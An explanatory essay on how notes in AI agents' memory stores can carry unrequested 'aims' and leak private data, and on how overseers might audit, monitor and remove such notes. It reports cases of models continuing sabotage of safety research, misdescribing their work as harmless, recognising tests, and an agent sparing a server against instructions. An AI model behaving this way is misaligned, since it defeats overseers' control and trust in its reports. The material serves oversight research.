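The trend seems to depend more on the content that had accumulated than on the order in which it arrived. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested this by shuffling the histories. Moving blocks of 50 interactions made little difference. Shuffling every interaction separately weakened the trend in some designs, especially one that arranges memories in a tree, but did not remove it.

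Memory designs that often retrieved summaries tended to have higher rates. In one case, a system read in two emails that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarised these amounts as a range for European staff, and the agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email. A summary could broaden an aim in the same way. Notes that server 12 must stay on during the migration and that some old servers host live projects might become "avoid shutting down old servers", an aim that nobody wrote or asked for.

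With programming agents, the team could detect violations without a judge by replacing passwords with unique strings and searching for those strings in the agent's reply, the files it wrote and the record of its tool calls. An agent can leave a password out of its reply and still copy it into a file, so checking only the reply would miss some violations. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in at most 10% of tests on OpenClaw but in up to 30% on SecLaw, a similar platform, so a model's result on one platform may not hold on another.

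The rates for the office assistants are probably too high. A language model judged the responses, and when people checked 855 pairs, they agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations it had attributed to memory and found none that it had missed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors do not depend on the size of the memory store, so they would inflate every rate without creating the upward trend.

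All of this concerns harmless notes that led to leaks and mistakes, not aims. A tester can see a leaked medical record in the reply, but the only sign of an aim may be an omission, such as one server missing from a list of machines the agent switched off. To notice the omission, the tester has to know what the agent should have done.

### Checking recalled notes before the agent answers

In this account, memory can cause a violation only if an unsuitable note is in the context, so a program can check for such notes after retrieval and before the agent answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that identifies the people, things and attributes mentioned in the request and in each recalled note, then checks where they match and where their contexts differ. It also uses the notes' similarity scores, ages and sources. If it predicts a violation, the software can remove the suspicious notes,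 answer without memory, or send the request for verification.

On requests that the monitor had not seen before, its recall was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the registrar, so it caught nearly all the violations. A monitor that flagged everything would have a recall of 1, however. Al-Tawaha and colleagues do not state a false alarm rate, but they give F1 scores of 0.692 and 0.573, from which precision, the share of warnings that were correct, follows approximately. If R is recall and P is precision,

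P = F1 · R / (2R − F1)

This gives about 0.54 for the medical practice and 0.40 for the registrar, so roughly 46% of the warnings at the medical practice and 60% at the registrar were false. These values are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs.

The false alarm rate in the usual sense is the share of safe answers that the monitor flags. It also depends on v, the share of test cases that were violations:

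false alarm rate = v · R · (1 − P) / (P · (1 − v))

If 10% of the test cases were violations, the false alarm rate would be about 9% for the medical practice and 16% for the registrar. If 30% were, it would be about 36% and 62%. Violations should be much rarer in everyday use, so each warning would be less likely to be correct. With a 9% false alarm rate and one violation in every 100 answers, about one warning in ten would be correct. The true figures may be worse, because the monitor learned to predict labels from the same judge that attributed too many violations to memory.

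This monitor would probably overlook the server note, because it looks for mismatches, such as one patient's records in a reply to another. The note and the shutdown request are about the same servers. A monitor for aims would have to check whether a recalled note calls for something the user has not requested or has asked the agent not to do. In the shutdown session the conflict is plain, because the user wants every expired server off and the note makes an exception. The conflict would be less obvious if the user only wanted a smaller hosting bill. No published study appears to have tested a monitor for aims.

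Even a good monitor detects an aim only when the system recalls it, which may be the first time the aim can do harm. Finding it earlier requires searching the system's stored memories.

### Testing the notes one by one

The snapshot method suggests a procedure for finding aims in advance. An overseer would read the whole store, write a matching request for each note that might be an aim, record which notes the system recalls, and compare what the agent does with and without each note. Researchers have tried versions of some of these steps separately, but no published study appears to have tested the full procedure on aims that agents wrote themselves. The rest of this section is therefore partly a proposal.

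Reading the store finds notes even if no request would retrieve them. A language model can do much of the reading. When Das and colleagues used one to screen each note before the agent saved it, the share of runs in which a misaligned goal reached a second agent and led it to act fell from 58% to 27%.

An overseer can also compare the whole store with what the agent's own search returns. *MemAudit* (2026), a protocol for testing how well memory systems retain facts about simulated users, does this to find out why a fact is missing. A fact that is in the store but not in the search results points to a retrieval problem, and the same pattern for an aim indicates that the aim is dormant.

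This comparison could take little computing, because the agent does not have to run. The overseer could take 1,000 past requests and run each one through the search. With 500 notes, that is 500,000 similarity calculations, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. This would give an estimated retrieval rate for every note. For example, 12 of the 1,000 requests might retrieve the server note, all of them about servers. A note that contains an instruction and is rarely retrieved deserves a closer look. In systems where the agent decides whether to search, these rates would be too high, since the agent would not have searched every time.

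Reading the memory store once shows only what it contains that day. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of how AI companions describe themselves, notes that users who can see a memory store cannot see what it has discarded or whether an entry was ever reinforced. If the office agent had added an exception for server 12 to the shutdown script and later deleted its note, the store would show no sign of the exception. Saving old versions of the store and searching the scripts and documents that the agent has changed would both help.

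The matching request should give the agent a chance to act on the note. Asking "What do you know about server 12?" would retrieve the note but give the agent nothing to do except answer. A better test is to ask the agent to switch off every server whose shutdown date has passed, in a simulated workspace where server 12 is on the list. The overseer could add less direct requests, such as cutting the hosting bill, to find out whether they also lead the agent to act on the note. If the agent acts on the note in 20% of matching sessions, 14 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it do so at least once.

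Developers can use a log of each search's query and the notes it returned to tell whether the agent ignored the relevant note in a session or never received it. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for programmers who work with AI agents, also reports whether each recalled note changed what the agent did. It relies on the underlying model to judge this, and the evidence from everyday use comes from nine developers over one week.

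Running the same request with and without the note is a more direct check. For a note m, a request x, a store M and a behaviour B, the effect of the note is

Δ(m, x) = P(B | x, M) − P(B | x, M without m)

Suppose the behaviour is leaving server 12 on, and the overseer runs the shutdown request 20 times under each of three conditions. The numbers are made up.

| Memory available to the agent | Runs in which server 12 stays on |
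|---|---|
| Full copy of the store | 14 of 20 |
| The same copy without the server note | 2 of 20 |
| None | 0 of 20 |

The estimated effect of the note is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The two cases that remain without the note may come from another note, such as a record that the agent spared the server once before. If server 12 had also stayed on in 14 of the 20 runs without memory, the cause would be the model's weights or its standing instructions, and deleting the note would not help.

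Deleting a note from the store also changes the search results, because the next-best match takes its place. To measure the effect of the note alone, the overseer should remove it after the search and before the text reaches the model. To test whether deletion would fix the problem, the overseer should delete it from the store before a normal search. The two tests will give different results if the replacement note contains a copy of the aim.

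Another method, also called *MemAudit* (2026), investigates harm that has already happened. It looks for a small set of notes whose removal reduces the harmful behaviour, without being told which notes an attacker planted. With a dormant aim, there may be no incident to replay, so the overseer has to invent a request that would cause one.

After deleting an aim, the overseer would need to rerun the matching requests. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and saved memories from their test accounts, waited 48 hours, and could still recover some details from every assistant. On average, the share of responses that disclosed the detail ranged from 2% for Claude to 18% for ChatGPT. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on how to repair later copies of a bad note, or on whether its influence returns once the agent resumes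 learning. They point out that one successful run is enough to prove an attack works, but proving recovery requires checking every place from which the influence could return.

### Starting from a bad history

Testers can also skip retrieval by running a continuation evaluation, which gives the model a record of earlier misaligned reasoning or actions as if they were its own. They then check whether the model continues the misaligned behavior or reports it.

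The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used this method on Anthropic's models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026). In its scenarios, the model worked as a research agent inside an AI company. Another model generated realistic records of attempts to sabotage safety research, and the team cut these off at various points. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. None of the four started sabotage when the history was clean, so a test that used only clean histories would have found no difference between them.

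When Mythos Preview continued sabotage after a history that included reasoning about the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless while reasoning otherwise in 65% of cases. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 5% to 8% of cases. UK AISI does not know why the models differ. This is another reason to check what an agent did instead of relying on its summary.

A misaligned model would find it hard to pass such a test every time. According to *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), it would have to tell real histories from inserted ones, always report the misalignment in the inserted ones, and never reveal its own in the real ones. But models may recognise the tests and behave better in them than in deployment. When UK AISI asked the models it tested to distinguish its scenarios from real deployment data, all of them could do so reliably.

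For stored aims, a continuation evaluation measures something like the use rate, because the misaligned material is in the context from the start. It does not measure how often retrieval would put that material there. A version for the office agent could begin with a note recording that the agent had spared server 12, followed by a request to finish the shutdown. A memory file may also be a more convincing starting point than an inserted history. An agent never remembers writing its notes, so a note written by someone else need not look out of place.

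UK AISI's published results start from earlier actions, not memory files. In October 2026, Das and colleagues published experiments that are closer to a memory test, because a normal agent inherits notes from a misaligned one. They also inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In five of the eight cases where these sessions added substantially to the memory, the final agent still acted on the inherited goal about as often as it could have. In another case, an agent in an intervening session recognised the note as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, and later agents stopped following it. Ordinary work can therefore expose an unwanted aim, but these agents received the entire memory each time. With selective recall, an agent doing unrelated work would not usually see the note.

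### Aims that are hard to recognise

A note such as "Server 12 is exempt from shutdowns" reads like a fact about the company's equipment, so a reader looking for harmful instructions will probably miss it. It may help to ask how each note would change what the agent does, and then whether anyone wanted that change. The drawback is that the first question also picks out every preference and working rule in the store, since those are supposed to affect the agent's behavior.

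An aim may also be spread over several notes. Suppose an agent has one note that Priya's forecasts run on server 12 and another not to interrupt the forecasts before May. Neither mentions a shutdown, but an agent that recalls both may keep the server on. Comparing runs with and without each note would work well here, because removing either one should change the result. The comparison would fail if two notes contained the same exemption and the agent recalled both, because removing only one would change nothing and each would look harmless.

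A store of 500 notes contains 124,750 pairs, so it is easier to start from a request and test only the notes the agent retrieves for it. If a search returns five notes, there are 32 combinations of present and absent notes, which is few enough to test. This becomes harder if the agent searches several times during a task, because each search can add more notes.

All these methods work only if somebody can read the store. When a chat did not ask the assistant to remember anything, Gemini's and Copilot's memory pages showed none of the chat's invented details, but separate questions recovered 30% of them from Gemini and 35% from Copilot. Users of such products have to rely on questions, despite their problems, although the developer may be able to see more. Some experimental systems store memories as numbers inside a neural network instead of as text. An overseer can't read these memories or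 remove them one at a time, and may only be able to compare the agent's behaviour with the whole memory on and off.

Reading an agent's memory store can seriously invade users' privacy. Jarin and colleagues found that assistants had saved details about health, finances and family relationships. An employer has stronger grounds for inspecting an office agent's notes about servers than a company has for reading a personal assistant's notes about its user. A program could screen the notes on the user's own device and show people only the suspicious ones, but false alarms would still expose private notes that contain no dormant aim.

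Testing also takes a lot of computing. To test 500 notes, with 14 runs with each note and 14 without it, an overseer would need 14,000 agent sessions. If a model first picked out 40 notes that might be aims, the number would fall to 1,120, but the model could miss the note that matters. The overseer would have to repeat some of the tests as the store changed. Human attention is even more limited than computing. Anthropic uses language models to screen most of its internal agent work, then filters the results so that researchers read around 50 transcripts a week.

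### What the remedies cost

Some changes to a memory system would make dormant aims less common or easier to find, but most would also make the memory less useful. The server note may be worth keeping, because if Priya's project depends on the machine, an agent that has forgotten this could do more damage than one that remembers it.

An expiry date is the simplest remedy. If every note lapsed after 90 days unless someone renewed it, an exemption written in January would be gone by May. But the same rule would also delete a reminder to renew a security certificate next year and a note that a user is allergic to nuts. Giving facts longer limits than instructions would prevent some of these losses, but the system would have to tell the two apart, and the exemption reads like a fact. Renewing important notes would also take people's time, and they may start to approve everything.

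Favouring recent notes has a similar drawback. Violations barely grew in the designs that favoured them most strongly, because those designs hardly ever retrieved old material. But an agent with such a memory would also lose most of what it learned more than a few weeks earlier, and keeping that knowledge is much of the reason for having a memory.

Keeping memories in separate stores limits which tasks can bring up an aim. If the agent kept its infrastructure notes apart from its finance notes, a request about the hosting bill could not retrieve the exemption. It would also miss the warning about Priya's forecasts, so the agent might recommend cancelling the machine they run on. The overseer would also have more stores to read, and an aim may go longer without being recalled, though it would affect fewer kinds of work. A separate list of intentions is easier to inspect, but it includes only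 the aims that the system recognises as aims.

Switching memory off for risky tasks would prevent recalled notes from affecting them, but the agent would also lose the context that makes it good at those tasks. The agent could instead ask before acting on an old note: "I have a note from January to keep server 12 running. Does that still apply?" This keeps the information, tells the user that the aim exists, and lets them correct it. If the agent asked about every recalled note, people would soon stop reading the questions, so it could ask only when a note would change something that is hard to undo or go against the request. Leaving a server on is easy to undo, so only the second condition would apply in this example.

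Keeping the original wording of notes, with their date and source, would make them easier to check and avoid errors like the invented severance payment. Systems summarize notes because full records take up more of the context and cost more to process. A system could store both, giving the agent the summary and the overseer the original. That would preserve most of the usefulness of summaries, but the overseer would have more to read, and the system would keep private details that a summary might have dropped.
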